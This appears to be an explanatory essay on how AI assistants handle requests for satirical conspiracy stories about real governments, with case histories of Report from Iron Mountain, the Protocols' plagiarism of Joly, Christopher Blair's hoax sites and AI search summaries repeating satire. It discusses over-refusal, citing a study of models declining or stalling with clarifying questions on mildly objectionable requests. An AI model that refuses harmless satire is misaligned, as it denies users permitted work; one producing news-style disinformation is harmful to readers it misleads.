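# How AI assistants should respond to requests for satirical conspiracy stories about real governments and people

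## What people ask for, and the ways an assistant can answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write fiction on request, including political comedy about real governments and people. One form is the satirical conspiracy story, in which a real government or person secretly carries out an invented plot. Most of these stories are ordinary political satire, but a few would pass for news if somebody copied them without the parts that show they are jokes.

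Suppose a user asks for a comic story in which the Norwegian government is hiding that the fjords are inflatable. Civil servants let them down every October and pump them up again for the cruise season, and when a journalist finds a valve, the ministry denies everything. Another user asks for satire of the same length about the Norwegian government hiding something, with the same denial at the end. In this story, the government is hiding two years of test results that show contaminated tap water in Bergen, and the user wants a date, an unnamed official and the flat prose of a news agency.

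The story about the fjords is unlikely to change anyone's travel plans, but the one about Bergen's water might well lead some people there to stop drinking it. Both requests involve real governments and both users said they wanted satire, so a rule that considers only the subject or the stated purpose will treat them alike.

### What the words mean

Satire criticises a real target through exaggeration, irony or invention, and its writer expects readers to see that it is not literal. Parody is satire that imitates a recognisable form or voice, such as a news report or a politician's speech. The tap-water request is for parody, but the fjord story could take any form.

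Declercq (2018) argues in *A Definition of Satire (And Why a Definition Matters)* that satire is a genre that sets out both to critique and to entertain. Many other scholars think satire has no strict definition, only a loose family resemblance among its examples. Declercq counts as satire a *Last Week Tonight* segment in which John Oliver spent about thirteen minutes explaining how FIFA, football's governing body, would take the profits of the 2014 World Cup out of Brazil. Declercq does not count a segment of the BBC's *Mock the Week* in which panellists looking at a picture of FIFA's president mostly joked about his name.

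By that standard the inflatable fjords may not be satire, unless the writer uses them to criticise ministries that deny the obvious. But deciding whether a request is satire does little to help an assistant tell whether it is safe. Genuine satire can be vile, and Declercq gives the example of *Die Brennessel*, the Nazis' antisemitic satire magazine. A joke with no critique in it is usually harmless. Declercq also warns that the word "satire" has become a "fig leaf" for malicious humour.

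Disinformation is false material that someone spreads knowing it is false and meaning to deceive, while misinformation is spread without that intent. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* distinguishes them slightly differently, by whether the person sharing the material means to cause harm. Under either definition, the term depends on what a person is doing with a text, so the text alone can't show which applies. First Draft's *Understanding Information disorder*, a guide by the misinformation researcher Claire Wardle, notes that disinformation often turns into misinformation as people who believe it pass it on. The same three hundred words about Bergen could be satire when the writer drafts them, disinformation when someone removes the title to deceive readers, and misinformation when a worried relative who believes them sends them on.

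### Why a conspiracy story is harder to judge

*Of Conspiracy Theories*, by the philosopher Brian Keeley (1999), defines a conspiracy theory as a proposed explanation of some historical event by the actions of a relatively small group of people working in secret. Much later work starts from this definition, which leaves open whether the theory is true. In everyday use the term implies that the theory is false, but philosophers have generally preferred the neutral version, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*. One reason to prefer it is that some conspiracies, such as Watergate, were real. Because governments do sometimes hide things, a reader can't tell from the bare outline of the tap-water story that it is made up.

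According to Keeley, the theories that people ought not to believe contradict an official account, assume wicked motives and connect events that look unrelated. They also rely heavily on what Keeley called errant data, details that the official account leaves unexplained or that contradict it. A competent writer of a satirical conspiracy story will reproduce most of these features, because they make the imitation recognisable.

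With most satire, a denial settles whether the story is true. If a comic article has the finance minister proposing a tax on sneezing, the ministry can reply that it has no such plan, and readers have little reason to doubt it. But a conspiracy story already presents official denials as part of the conspiracy. Keeley observed that believers often treat a cover story as the most damning evidence, and knew of no other kind of theory whose supporters treat evidence against it as evidence for it. A London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2019) calls this habit of thought "self-sealing".

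Absurdity has the same weakness as a signal of satire. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed some 168 people, a state trooper stopped the bomber, Timothy McVeigh, in a car with no visible licence plates. McVeigh may just have been careless, but Jim Keith, who wrote a book questioning the official account, listed this among the oddities that he thought cast doubt on McVeigh's guilt. He reasoned that no real bomber would be so stupid. A satirist puts the valve in the fjord to show that the story is a joke, but a reader who thinks like Keith could take it for a mistake that exposed a real plot.

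Keeley did not think it necessarily irrational to discount contrary evidence, since real conspirators do try to mislead investigators. But he argued that a false theory has to include more and more people in the conspiracy as time passes and no proof turns up. The inflatable fjords story would have to include every ship's captain and most of the population of Norway, while the tap-water story needs only a laboratory and perhaps a dozen officials. This seems to explain why the fjord story is safe better than its silliness does, although Keeley was writing about what people should believe, and some people will believe things they shouldn't.

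### Poe's law

In 2005, during an argument about creationism on the website christianforums.com, one user told another that it was good he had included a winking face, since people might otherwise think he was serious. A member named Nathan Poe wrote that "without a winking smiley or other blatant display of humor", any parody of a creationist will fool somebody. This became known as Poe's law, and people now apply it to extreme views of every sort.

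In *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse*, the philosopher Scott Aikin (2012) distinguishes several versions of Poe's law. The weakest is that some readers will regularly mistake parodies of religious extremism for the real thing, which is close to a truism about irony. A stronger version holds that for every parody page there is a sincere page at least as extreme. This leads to the version that matters most for an assistant, which is that if a parody carries no overt cue, nothing in its content allows a reader to tell it from a sincere text. Listeners assume by default that a speaker is sincere, and in conversation a tone of voice can override that assumption. Written parody needs some other cue.

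Aikin clarifies what people mean when they invoke the law but does not claim to show that any version of it is true. The article's evidence is anecdotal. In 2007 a commentator on the American television programme *Fox and Friends* repeated a spoof article about a school district in Maine that had set up a "ham task force" to stop pupils' sandwiches from offending their Muslim classmates. He insisted that he was not making it up. The next year, people used emails and blogs to share a parody blog in the name of Sarah Palin, then the Republican candidate for vice-president, as further proof of her incompetence. Aikin's explanation is that people who already expect the worst of an opponent are primed to notice more of it. If that is right, a story's plausibility depends partly on the reader, and an assistant cannot judge it from the wording alone.

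Satirists who know about the problem can avoid it. In 2017 Peter McIndoe started Birds Aren't Real, a mock movement much like the fjord story but kept up for years. It claimed that the US government had killed every bird in the country and replaced them with surveillance drones. Its followers know that this is untrue, according to PMCSA's *Birds Aren’t Real* (2023), a case study from the office of New Zealand's Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor. In an interview quoted in Little Bit Human's *Dissecting Gen Z’s ‘Birds Aren’t Real’ Conspiracy Theory*, McIndoe called the idea deliberately "preposterous" and spoke of taking care that nothing became too realistic.

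Even so, the fact-checking site Snopes investigated whether the movement was satire, because McIndoe had begun playing a true believer in public. Snopes' *What Is the ‘Birds Aren’t Real’ Movement?* established that it was satire partly by looking outside his performance, to an old Facebook post in which he had called the movement satirical.

### The possible replies

An assistant has more options than yes and no. Ali Jalal-Kamali of the University of Southern California sorted the replies of six AI models to requests with a mildly objectionable slant, such as comforting a bereaved friend in an excessively cheerful tone. None of the requests concerned satire, but the kinds of reply in Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, carry over well enough. For the tap-water request they might look like this:

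| Reply | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Write it as asked | The assistant writes the agency report, with the date and the unnamed official. |
| Write it with a disavowal | The assistant writes the same report and adds a line on top stating that the events are invented. |
| Write it with changes | The assistant keeps the agency style, but has the ministry blame the results on disloyal fish. |
| Offer an alternative | The assistant declines the report and proposes a comic monologue by the ministry's spokesman. |
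| Decline | The assistant replies that it will not write the piece, and stops there. |

An assistant can also ask a question first, for instance when the user plans to publish the piece. The models Jalal-Kamali tested differed greatly in which of these responses they chose. Before any extra pressure from the user, Claude Opus 4.7 asked for clarification on 60 of 100 requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with all 100. When the user pressed for the objectionable slant, the share of replies that declined it and offered something else ranged from 12% for Llama 3.3 to 91% for Opus. Flat refusals were rare, and only Llama gave any. Counting only refusals would miss most of these differences, so researchers use formal schemes for coding replies.

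Two of the categories, disavowals and changes, need care when the request is for satire. Jalal-Kamali treats a satirical frame as a kind of disavowal, which makes sense if the user wanted something sincere. When the user asked for satire, the frame is part of the request, and only an added statement that the text is untrue or not endorsed should count as a disavowal. Changes can amount to a soft refusal, a reply that appears to help but leaves out what the user asked for. With the disloyal fish, the joke is still about the Norwegian government, whereas a story about the water supply of "a small northern country" drops that target.

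### Two ways to get it wrong

An assistant that declines the fjord story is over-refusing, because the request is harmless. If it writes the tap-water report for someone who means to post it as news, it has supplied usable disinformation.

Over-refusal harms the user, who notices it at once and can rephrase the request, try another assistant or write the story unaided. One such refusal does little harm, but the harm is greater if an assistant with many users regularly declines jokes about governments, because ridicule is an ordinary way to criticise governments.

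Supplying disinformation mostly harms people outside the conversation, such as the families in Bergen buying bottled water and the officials whose denials now sound like a cover-up. They can't complain to the assistant, and the user who got what he wanted has no reason to, so a company that learns mainly from its users' complaints will presumably hear far more about over-refusal. But anyone who can write two paragraphs in the style of a news agency can manage without an assistant. That limits the harm of a single answer, though it is less reassuring when a user wants a hundred versions in a dozen languages.

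Both errors are hard to avoid because the assistant sees the request but not how the story will later be used. Studying the text more closely will not reveal that. *FakeSpotter* (2026), a paper on a tool for detecting misinformation, notes that satire shares emotional language, villains and unfalsifiable claims with misinformation but has the opposite intent, and treats this as a limit on any classifier that works from wording alone. *WISE* (2025), which compares small language models at separating satire from fake news, starts from the same difficulty, that satire copies the style of news but differs in intent. An assistant has somewhat more to go on, since it also sees the request and can ask about it. But an honest answer tells it only about the user, and someone else may use the story to deceive people.

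Something like this happened in France before the 2017 presidential election. The satirical site Le Gorafi published a story that the candidate Emmanuel Macron felt dirty after touching poor people's hands. According to First Draft, partisan Facebook pages then repeated the claim alongside real footage of Macron wiping his hands during a factory visit. The videos went viral, and a worker at another factory challenged Macron to shake his dirty, working-class hand. First Draft says that the first people to see a satirical story often recognize it as satire, but fewer do as others re-share it in screenshots and memes that no longer show its source.

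This kind of copying without context changes how the replies compare. A disclaimer at the top of the Bergen report helps only readers whose copy still includes it, and it can be deleted in a second. The disloyal fish are harder to remove because they are the ministry's explanation, so anyone who wanted to pass the story off as news would have to write a new explanation.

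## Two satires that became conspiracy texts: Report from Iron Mountain and The Dialogue in Hell

Around 1900, an unknown forger rewrote *The Dialogue in Hell*, a French satire of 1864, as the secret minutes of a Jewish plot to rule the world, and called the result *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*. *Report from Iron Mountain*, an American satire of 1967, was reprinted in full by the far right as a genuine government document. People still cite the *Protocols* and *Report from Iron Mountain* as evidence, long after journalists exposed the *Protocols* as a forgery and the *Report*'s author admitted it was a hoax.

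### A government study that never existed

Early in 1966 the Vietnam War briefly looked as though it might end, and share prices on Wall Street fell in what newspapers called a "peace scare". The editors of *Monocle*, a small satirical magazine in New York, decided to invent a secret study, commissioned under President Kennedy, of what permanent peace would do to the United States. In their story, the government had suppressed the study because its findings were so alarming. They took the idea to Leonard Lewin, an older satirist, who said he would have to write the study itself. The journalist Phil Tinline, who wrote a history of the hoax called *Ghosts of Iron Mountain* (2025), gave this account in an interview on Rhode Island PBS's *Story in the Public Square* (2025).

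Lewin signed only the introduction. In it, he wrote that a professor he called "John Doe" had given him the manuscript and had belonged to a "Special Study Group" of fifteen experts. The group took its nickname from a real site north of New York City, a former iron mine that held document vaults and nuclear shelters. The group concluded that war keeps the economy steady and holds society together, so the government should not give it up before finding substitutes. The substitutes it considered included slavery, eugenics, a faked threat from outer space and deliberate pollution.

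Most of the comedy lies in how calmly the experts discuss all this. A reviewer in The Spectator (1968) thought Lewin had the style of American research institutes exactly right, down to words like "conative" and "heuristic". He added that he hoped it was parody, since for all he knew Lewin always wrote like that. The footnotes cited real sources, according to Tinline's *Donald Trump and the power of hoaxes*.

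The publisher did as much as the prose to make people believe the book. In *A Lefty Reunion*, a *New Yorker* piece about the hoaxers, Boynton (1996) describes how E. L. Doctorow, then editor-in-chief of the Dial Press, presented it to his sales staff as serious nonfiction. When people asked Lewin about the book's origins, he said only that "it is what it is". The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who knew about the hoax, vouched for the book in the *Washington Post* under a pseudonym.

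The Dial Press published *Report from Iron Mountain* on October 16, 1967. A reporter called the White House to ask whether the study was real, and officials weren't sure. The story reached the front page of the *New York Times*, and President Johnson received worried memos before his staff concluded the book was fake. Many academics had taken it for a joke from the start. One history professor answered a reporter's call with "I didn't do it", according to U.S. News & World Report's *Hoax or Horror?* (1967).

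But the same article cited an "informed source" who said that a senior Kennedy official had set up the study group. Johnson reportedly "hit the roof" when he read the report and ordered it buried. Other sources told the magazine that Washington had cabled its embassies to play the book down. There was no study group, so the informed source was mistaken or making it up. Still, anyone who wanted to believe the book was real could now point to a national news magazine.

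### After the confession

Lewin admitted in the *New York Times Book Review* in March 1972 that he had written *Report from Iron Mountain*. He argued that nobody would have discussed its serious implications without its "ambiguous authenticity". He may have been right about his own book, since a labelled spoof of research-institute prose would probably not have reached the president. His argument is weaker as a general defence of hiding the joke. *U.S. News & World Report* compared the uproar over his book to the one over George Orwell's *1984*, which made its case against the state while being sold openly as a novel.

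Lewin expected people to forget the affair, and for some years most seem to have. After the book went out of print in 1980, its disappearance began to look like suppression. In *The Conspiracy Jokers* (2025), Reason's review of Tinline's book, the reviewer recalls being eighteen in 1988 when a friend handed over a photocopy, believing it was a leaked document. The reviewer read it and could not decide whether it was monstrous or a dry joke. Lewin had settled the question in a newspaper sixteen years earlier, but neither the reviewer nor the friend had seen it.

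In the mid-1980s Fletcher Prouty, a former Air Force officer who had worked with the CIA, used the report in a series of magazine articles to explain why Kennedy had been killed. Prouty was the model for the informant "Mr. X" in Oliver Stone's film *JFK* (1991). Mr. X tells the hero that society is organised around war, which closely paraphrases what Prouty had taken from Lewin. Prouty also gave a copy of the report to people on the extreme right.

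Willis Carto's organisation then reprinted the book without Lewin's permission. Carto was an admirer of Hitler who ran a network of far-right groups and a weekly newspaper, the *Spotlight*. American government documents have no copyright, so anyone who treated the report as genuine could also claim the right to reprint it. Lewin sued, and in a 1994 settlement he received more than a thousand of the pirated copies. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on whether the book was fiction.

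Lewin's denials did not help much either. Victor Navasky, a *Monocle* editor, told Boynton that the more Lewin denied the report was real, the more believers suspected him of being part of the cover-up. Keeley described this habit of treating evidence against a theory as evidence for it. Lewin had unintentionally made this easier by writing suppression into the plot.

Some believers also saw the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro as confirmation of the report. Lewin's experts had said that pollution would not be bad enough to replace war for another generation and a half, so these readers counted forward from 1967 and decided that the plan was on schedule.

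Reviewers disagree about how much any of this mattered. Kirkus Reviews' *Ghosts of Iron Mountain* calls the hoax "a progenitor of Trumpism". Appleyard, in *Paranoid Humanoid*, goes further and calls *Monocle*, "in one sense", the most influential publication ever. Tinline was more cautious, telling the *Columbia Journalism Review* that the report supplied supposed evidence for several conspiracist views, but that such mentalities "hunt around for food" and might have found something else. His judgment seems better, because the American militia movement of the 1990s would have been angry about gun control and the deadly federal sieges at Ruby Ridge and Waco even without Lewin.

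### A French satire with a new villain

Maurice Joly was a Paris lawyer who opposed Napoleon III when it was illegal to criticise the emperor's rule directly. In 1864 he published *The Dialogue in Hell Between Machiavelli and Montesquieu* anonymously in Brussels. In it, the ghosts of the two philosophers argue through twenty-five dialogues. Machiavelli explains how a modern ruler could turn a free country into a despotism by controlling the press, the courts and the public finances, and the methods he describes are Napoleon III's. Montesquieu is appalled, but his objections get shorter and weaker as the book goes on. French police seized copies at the border and traced the book to Joly, and a court sent him to prison.

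*The Dialogue in Hell* does not mention Jews. Nobody has identified for certain the forger who turned it into the *Protocols*, though *The Times* of London suspected somebody connected with the Okhrana, the tsar's secret police. A Russian newspaper printed the first version in 1903, and an official named Sergei Nilus included the text in a book in 1905. Few people paid attention until the revolution of 1917, when it seemed to some readers to explain what had happened to Russia. An English translation appeared in London in 1920. Both *The Times* and the *Spectator* called for an official inquiry into the supposed conspiracy, according to History Today's *A Racist Forgery is Revealed*.

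*The Times* found the answer by luck a year later. A Russian refugee in Constantinople had bought some old books from a former Okhrana officer, including a French volume with no title page. He noticed that a passage in it resembled one in the *Protocols* and showed it to the paper's correspondent, Philip Graves. Staff in London matched the volume to a copy of Joly's book in the British Museum. Graves set out the borrowings in three articles that August, which the paper reprinted as *The Truth About "The Protocols"* (1921).

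One of the passages he compared is about newspapers. In Joly's version, Machiavelli boasts that his press will have a hundred arms, like the god Vishnu, and will join hands with every shade of opinion in the country. In the *Protocols*, the forger gives this image to the Jewish "Elders", who promise that their newspapers will have hundreds of hands, like Vishnu, each feeling the pulse of public opinion.

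Graves counted about fifty paragraphs that merely paraphrased Joly. The first nineteen of the twenty-four protocols follow Joly's first seventeen dialogues in almost the same order. The forger also carelessly borrowed from the wrong side of the argument, giving the Elders Montesquieu's calculation of what a government loan costs over sixty years. The forger added references to Darwin, Marx and Nietzsche and to a future world ruler from the House of David. Another source was a chapter of Hermann Goedsche's Prussian novel *Biarritz* (1868), according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's page *The Times, August 17, 1921*.

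When the forger changed the villain, Joly's description of things a real government had already done also became a plan for the future. A good description of how despots behave will look like an accurate prediction whenever another despot comes along.

### What made reuse easy

Someone reprinting Lewin's text as fact would need to remove almost nothing. It has no jokes that break the tone, and its account of a suppressed study explains in advance both the missing records and the official denials. The plot also involves only fifteen experts and a few officials, who could plausibly keep a secret, so the report is closer to the story about contaminated tap water in Bergen than to the one about inflatable fjords.

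An assistant asked to write such a study today would see the text and perhaps the user's reasons, but not the publisher's catalogue, Galbraith's review or the author's five years of silence. Those three things did much to mislead readers. Readers in 1967 would have been much less likely to mistake the text for a real report if the cover had said "a satire by Leonard Lewin", though Carto could still have printed it later with a different cover.

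Joly's book looks much safer only because of its setting. Nobody could mistake a conversation between two dead philosophers in hell for the minutes of a real meeting, but once the forger discarded the setting, a detailed and fairly serious account of how to run a dictatorship remained. The target was also easy to replace, because Joly couldn't attack the emperor openly and spoke through Machiavelli instead. His preface even noted that some passages applied to all governments. Few copies survived, so few readers of the *Protocols* were likely to recognise the original.

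An absurd element protects a story only as far as the story depends on it. One useful check is to remove the jokes and see what is left. The fjord story has no plot without its valves and pumps, but plagiarists could still use Joly's dialogue without its setting in hell. An assistant should find it easier to spot a changed target than plain copying, at least when a user pastes in a satire of a politician and asks for the same text about an ethnic group. It can decline that request and still help with a satire like Joly's.

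### Whether exposure slowed belief

The proof that the *Protocols* were plagiarised persuaded some people at once. The Spectator (1921), which had discussed the text at length the year before, reported within days that most of it was shameless plagiarism. A week later it printed a letter signed "Sydenham", headed *The "Protocols"* (1921). Sydenham wrote that the discovery was "most interesting, but it explains nothing". He argued that the *Protocols* were obviously a compilation, so borrowings were to be expected, and that no French pamphlet could affect the accuracy of forecasts he said were now coming true.

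*The Times* hoped in a leading article that the legend could now "pass into oblivion". Thirteen years later Graves was still defending his findings in a sworn statement to a Swiss court. The archive catalogue AIM25 lists the statement under October 1934. The Holocaust Museum calls the *Protocols* the most widely distributed antisemitic publication of modern times and says it still circulates.

Lewin's case should have been easier to settle, because he was alive and said he had made the report up. Tinline told Salon, in *Save democracy sounds like save the status quo* (2025), that he has the publishing contract, which calls the work "PEACE HOAX BOOK". Yet videos from the 1990s that present the report as real are still online. In 2025 a presenter of the Rhode Island programme read out a version of the book's Wikipedia entry, which said that "those in control" call it a hoax to keep the plan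 secret.

According to a review of Tinline's book in the Bucks County Beacon, the 1967 version gradually faded after Lewin conceded it was a hoax. The confession may have contributed, but American involvement in Vietnam was also winding down, and bestsellers tend to fade within five years anyway. Nobody seems to have measured belief before and after either exposure, so the size of any effect is unknown.

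Lewin's confession failed with two kinds of later readers. Some, such as the student with the photocopy, had never heard of it, and a notice printed on every page might have reached them. Others knew that Lewin said he had written the book but thought he was lying. George Eaton, who published a pro-militia newsletter, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 1995 that the book was an official document, written "by the will of the President" and then hidden. A notice would not have persuaded Eaton, and he might have taken it as further evidence of a cover-up.

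### How much two rare cases can show

These two satires are famous because they became conspiracy texts, and nobody keeps a list of the satires that didn't. They can show how this happens, but they are almost no use for estimating how often. Satirical news that people copy without its satire label is probably a better guide to the ordinary risk.

Both cases were also unusual in important ways. Unlike most satirists, Lewin and his publisher set out to make readers unsure whether the report was real. Turning Joly's satire into the *Protocols* took a forger with a political purpose, who had at least one other book to plagiarize and might have managed without Joly's.

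Sometimes the cue that a work is satire disappears by accident. A British television company made a spoof documentary for April Fools' Day in 1977 but did not broadcast it until June, so viewers could not tell from the date that it was a spoof. According to Liberal England's *More missing scientists* (2026), an American panic about disappearing scientists has led people to rediscover the documentary.

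If a printer in Brussels had turned Joly away because someone might one day misuse the book, the forger would have lost a convenient source, but Napoleon III, who was actually ruling as a despot at the time, would have faced less criticism.

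## Satirical news copied without its label: Christopher Blair's websites

People began using Joly's and Lewin's satires as conspiracy texts only decades after they were written, but other websites have copied Christopher Blair's stories within hours. Blair, a former construction worker from Maine and a committed Democrat, has spent years inventing news about American politicians, mostly under the name America's Last Line of Defense. Many conservatives have shared his stories as true.

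### How the network worked

In a 2018 BBC profile, Subedar described how Blair wrote his stories. Blair picked a politician or a policy, typed "BREAKING" and wrote about 200 words without doing any research. One story was about the seizure of a Clinton Foundation ship carrying drugs, guns and sex slaves. He had also made up more than thirty amendments to the US Constitution, which has only 27. Google's advertising platform paid him for page views, and in 2014 he gave up his day job.

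In *If you're fooled by fake news, this man probably wrote it* (Gillin, 2017), Blair said his site could get more than a million views in a month. His most popular post drew 500,000 clicks. He published it at three in the afternoon on Election Day in 2016, hours before the polls closed, and it announced that Trump had won Florida. These are Blair's own figures, and Gillin pointed out that Blair invents stories for a living.

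Blair's site had 14 disclaimers by 2018, including "Nothing on this page is real", according to Art of the Prank's *Shooting Fish in a Barrel for Profit* (2018), which reposted a *Washington Post* profile of him. He also named characters Art Tubolls, an anagram of his pen name, Busta Troll. Most of the thousands of people who shared his posts still did not recognise them as satire.

One reason is that the notices were on the page itself, and NewsGuard's *America's Last Line of Defense Network* (2023) points out that no disclaimer appears beside the headline when somebody shares a story on social media. A Macedonian who had run a pro-Trump site told BuzzFeed News, in *How A Liberal Troll Became Spammers' Favorite Fake News Source*, that one of his articles had about 2,000 likes and 1,000 shares but only 500 visitors. If this one man's count is even roughly typical, many people who shared Blair's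 stories never opened the page with the notices on it. Researchers at Ohio State have tested whether readers heed a label when they do see it.

On March 4, 2017, Blair published a story that the FBI had a warrant for Barack Obama's arrest, and ended it with a picture of a guinea pig beside an American flag. Within a few hours, at least 19 websites had copied the story, including the picture. BuzzFeed News looked at 11 of his most popular recent hoaxes and found copies on 48 sites, at least 16 of them run from Macedonia. Most of the copyists wanted advertising money and didn't read closely. One site reposted, word for word, a story in which Blair complained about conservative websites "run by teenagers in Macedonia".

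This is a reason to doubt that the disloyal fish in the Bergen story would be enough to show readers it is satire. A joke in the plot does survive copying, but the people who copied Blair's stories felt no need to remove his jokes, because many readers never got that far or didn't mind them.

Blair used copyright law against sites that copied his stories. In June 2017 he got many Macedonian sites shut down, according to Schenk (2018) in *The Ultimate Christopher Blair and America's Last Line of Defense Reading List*. But when another copycat site went offline in October 2018, a new one replaced it a day later. Facebook's work with fact-checkers, which began in December 2016, did more damage to Blair himself. A story they rated false could lose up to 80% of its reach, though only after three days on average. Poynter (2018) reports that Blair then mostly switched from articles to images, because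 in most countries the fact-checkers could rate only links.

### Obama's royalties

On February 25, 2025, one of these images appeared on Blair's Facebook page. It claimed that DOGE, the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, had stopped paying Obama $2.6 million a year in royalties for the word "Obamacare", and that he had collected $39 million since 2010. Blair was reusing a joke from 2017, when his network invented a $411 million version.

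*Claim DOGE Halted $2.6 Million Annual Payment To Obama For 'Obamacare Royalties'* (Schenk, 2025) reports that the first comment under the image linked to a full article. In the article, a clause hidden in the health law paid Obama whenever anybody used the nickname, and a DOGE employee called Rufus Clapp was shocked to find it. The image had a small satire notice but neither of those jokes, so Blair himself had removed much of the context before anybody copied it. MEAWW's *Did DOGE stop $2.6M annual payment to Barack Obama for 'Obamacare royalties'?* reports that the post had more than 3,300 reactions and 6,500 shares.

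By February 27 a user on Threads had repeated the claim almost word for word. FactCheck.org's *Posts Spread False Claim About DOGE Halting Supposed Obamacare 'Royalties'* (2025) notes that Blair's image had a satire stamp, while the other posts did not identify the claim as satire. Large conservative accounts on X also repeated it. The Daily Dot's *No, DOGE didn't unearth $40 million in secret payments to Obama* quotes one reader's reply, "Obama needs to pay it back!" Schenk, who co-founded the fact-checking site Lead Stories, was already taking screenshots of the post that day, and PolitiFact published a fact check on March 5.

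The story kept spreading anyway. On March 28 an X account called The Patriot Oasis posted a version that put the payment at $2.5 million. On November 9 President Trump shared a screenshot of that version with his 11 million followers on Truth Social, adding "WOW!" Tuquero asked the White House whether Trump was referring to the satirical story but got no answer (*Is Obama getting royalties from Obamacare?*, 2025). A post on Blair's page boasted that the president had "re-truthed one of our most popular stories ever".

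In February 2026 a Facebook page posted that Kash Patel, the FBI director, had demanded that Obama return $120 million earned from his "ownership" of Obamacare. In *Patel, Kennedy, Buttigieg, Vince Gill, Others Are Not Demanding Obama Return Millions*, Miller (2026) found nearly identical posts in which Madonna and several others made the same demand. In May Trump shared the version about Senator John Kennedy, who told NOTUS, "I didn't say that" (*Trump Posted a Fake Quote Attributed to Sen. John Kennedy*).

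CNN's fact-check, Dale's *In wild late-night posting spree, Trump attacks Obama with imaginary quote*, traced the Kennedy quote to Blair and cited Lead Stories. But Miller had traced only the royalties claim to him, and the quote seems to have come from whoever was swapping the names. By this point people were retelling Blair's plot rather than copying his text, so no label on the original would have reached their readers.

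### Blair's defence

Blair says that his work is satire and that it exposes the gullibility and bigotry of the people who share it. He told Subedar that his group had got hundreds of extreme users' profiles taken down and some people fired. He wrote to NewsGuard that "people need to be held responsible for what they believe", and that he made sure his stories "couldn't possibly look real". His collaborator John Prager told Poynter nearly the opposite, that good satire "should at first glance appear real to its target audience", and he thought labels weakened it.

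Snopes' *Fake News Purveyors Apologize for 'Satire' Story Calling Fallen Soldier a Deserter* (2017) questions whether anything except the disclaimer made the articles satire. The story it covers used the real name and photograph of Sergeant La David Johnson, who had just died in Niger, and accused him of desertion. It had about 1,300 engagements on Facebook before Blair's team took it down, and other sites quickly republished it, according to Poynter (2017). Blair apologised and agreed he should have used a fake name and picture.

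Blair also told Gillin that he wasn't changing anyone's mind. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, replied that he knew of no research supporting this excuse. Michelle Amazeen of Boston University added that repetition makes a false claim familiar, and familiar claims are easier to believe.

The critics seem mostly right. Blair's main targets are his readers rather than Obama, and the trick works only if some of them believe him. The stories may well be satire for his liberal fans, who know what he is doing. For everyone else they come close to disinformation, even if he means to fool those readers only for a while. A user who asks an assistant for a story that the other side will fall for is asking for the same thing, even if the story will have a notice at the top.

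Still, his notices had some value. Schenk told Subedar that Blair's stories were easy to debunk because most were labeled as fake, and that they led him to people who copied them without disclaimers.

### How far false stories travel

*The spread of true and false news online* (Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, 2018) compared how true and false stories spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. The researchers took stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated and traced about 126,000 cascades, each an original tweet and its retweets, involving about three million people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers allowed for differences between accounts, such as follower counts. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The gap was widest for politics and remained when the researchers removed bots.

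They also found that false stories were more novel and that replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust, which fits Blair's headlines. But a retweet doesn't show belief, and fact-checkers tend to choose stories that are already attracting attention. The researchers partly addressed the second problem by testing a sample that fact-checkers hadn't picked, and got similar results. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the data and found that true and false cascades of the same size spread in almost the same way. So people seem more likely to share false stories, but those stories don't need to spread in a different way to reach more people.

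A few people share most of the links to fake news. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched 16,442 accounts to registered voters and found that 0.1% of them shared about 80% of the links to fake news sources. Sahar Baribi-Bartov, Briony Swire-Thompson and Nir Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, studied a panel of more than 660,000 voters during the 2020 election and found that 0.3% of the accounts shared 80% of the links to fake news. Both studies identified fake news by the website it came from, so they would not have counted a screenshot like the one Trump posted.

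Corrections tend to arrive after most of the sharing. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied the notes that X users write to correct misleading posts. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the whole life of a post. The Daily Dot reported that some of the X posts about Obama's royalties got such notes.

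### Trump, Ukraine and the bot farms

On October 14, 2026, about three weeks before the US midterm elections, the Betoota Advocate published a story headlined "Trump Accuses Ukraine Of Midterm Election Interference After Russian Bot Farm Strikes". The Australian satirical site pretends to be the local newspaper of Betoota, a ghost town in Queensland. In the story, Trump tells reporters aboard Air Force One that Ukraine has meddled in the election by bombing bot farms in Russia, causing a sharp drop in social media activity around the world.

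The joke is that the bot farms are the real interference, yet destroying them counts as meddling. But the opening sentence contains only Trump's accusation that the Ukrainian government has meddled in the midterms. Anyone who copied that sentence alone would have a plausible news item about a real president and a country at war. The writer could have made the story safer without weakening the joke by mentioning the bombed bot farms in the first sentence.

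Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Accuse Ukraine Of Midterm Election Interference* (2026) appeared the next day. Its writer, Ed Payne, identified the site as satirical and found no matching reports from established outlets on Google News or Yahoo News. This is good evidence that the story was false, because reporters were very unlikely to ignore such an accusation. Payne gives no share counts and names nobody who believed the story, so the case shows how easily it could mislead people but not that it did.

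In two other cases that autumn, the notice was on the account rather than in the text of the post. Lead Stories' *FAKE Story Claims Trump Folded Arms* (2026) covers a post about Trump's reaction to a question on Chinese election meddling. The post's disclaimer was on the account's profile page. In November a comedian invented White House sources who said Trump had let the election be stolen on purpose to expose the Democrats. Lead Stories' *NO Evidence White House Sources Said Trump 'Allowed Election To Be Stolen'* (2026) found that the account's label identified its owner as a comedian. A screenshot of the text would leave that label out.

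### When a chatbot does the copying

A search engine that summarises web pages can accidentally remove the context that marks a story as satire. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, included advice to eat at least one small rock a day. The advice came from a 2021 *Onion* article that a fracking software company had reposted on its site.

The BBC reported a similar case in April 2025. Ben Black, who runs the Welsh community news site Cwmbran Life, claimed in a 2020 April Fools' story that Cwmbran held a world record for its density of roundabouts. He changed the wording the same day to make clear it was a joke. Five years later he found Google's AI presenting the record as real.

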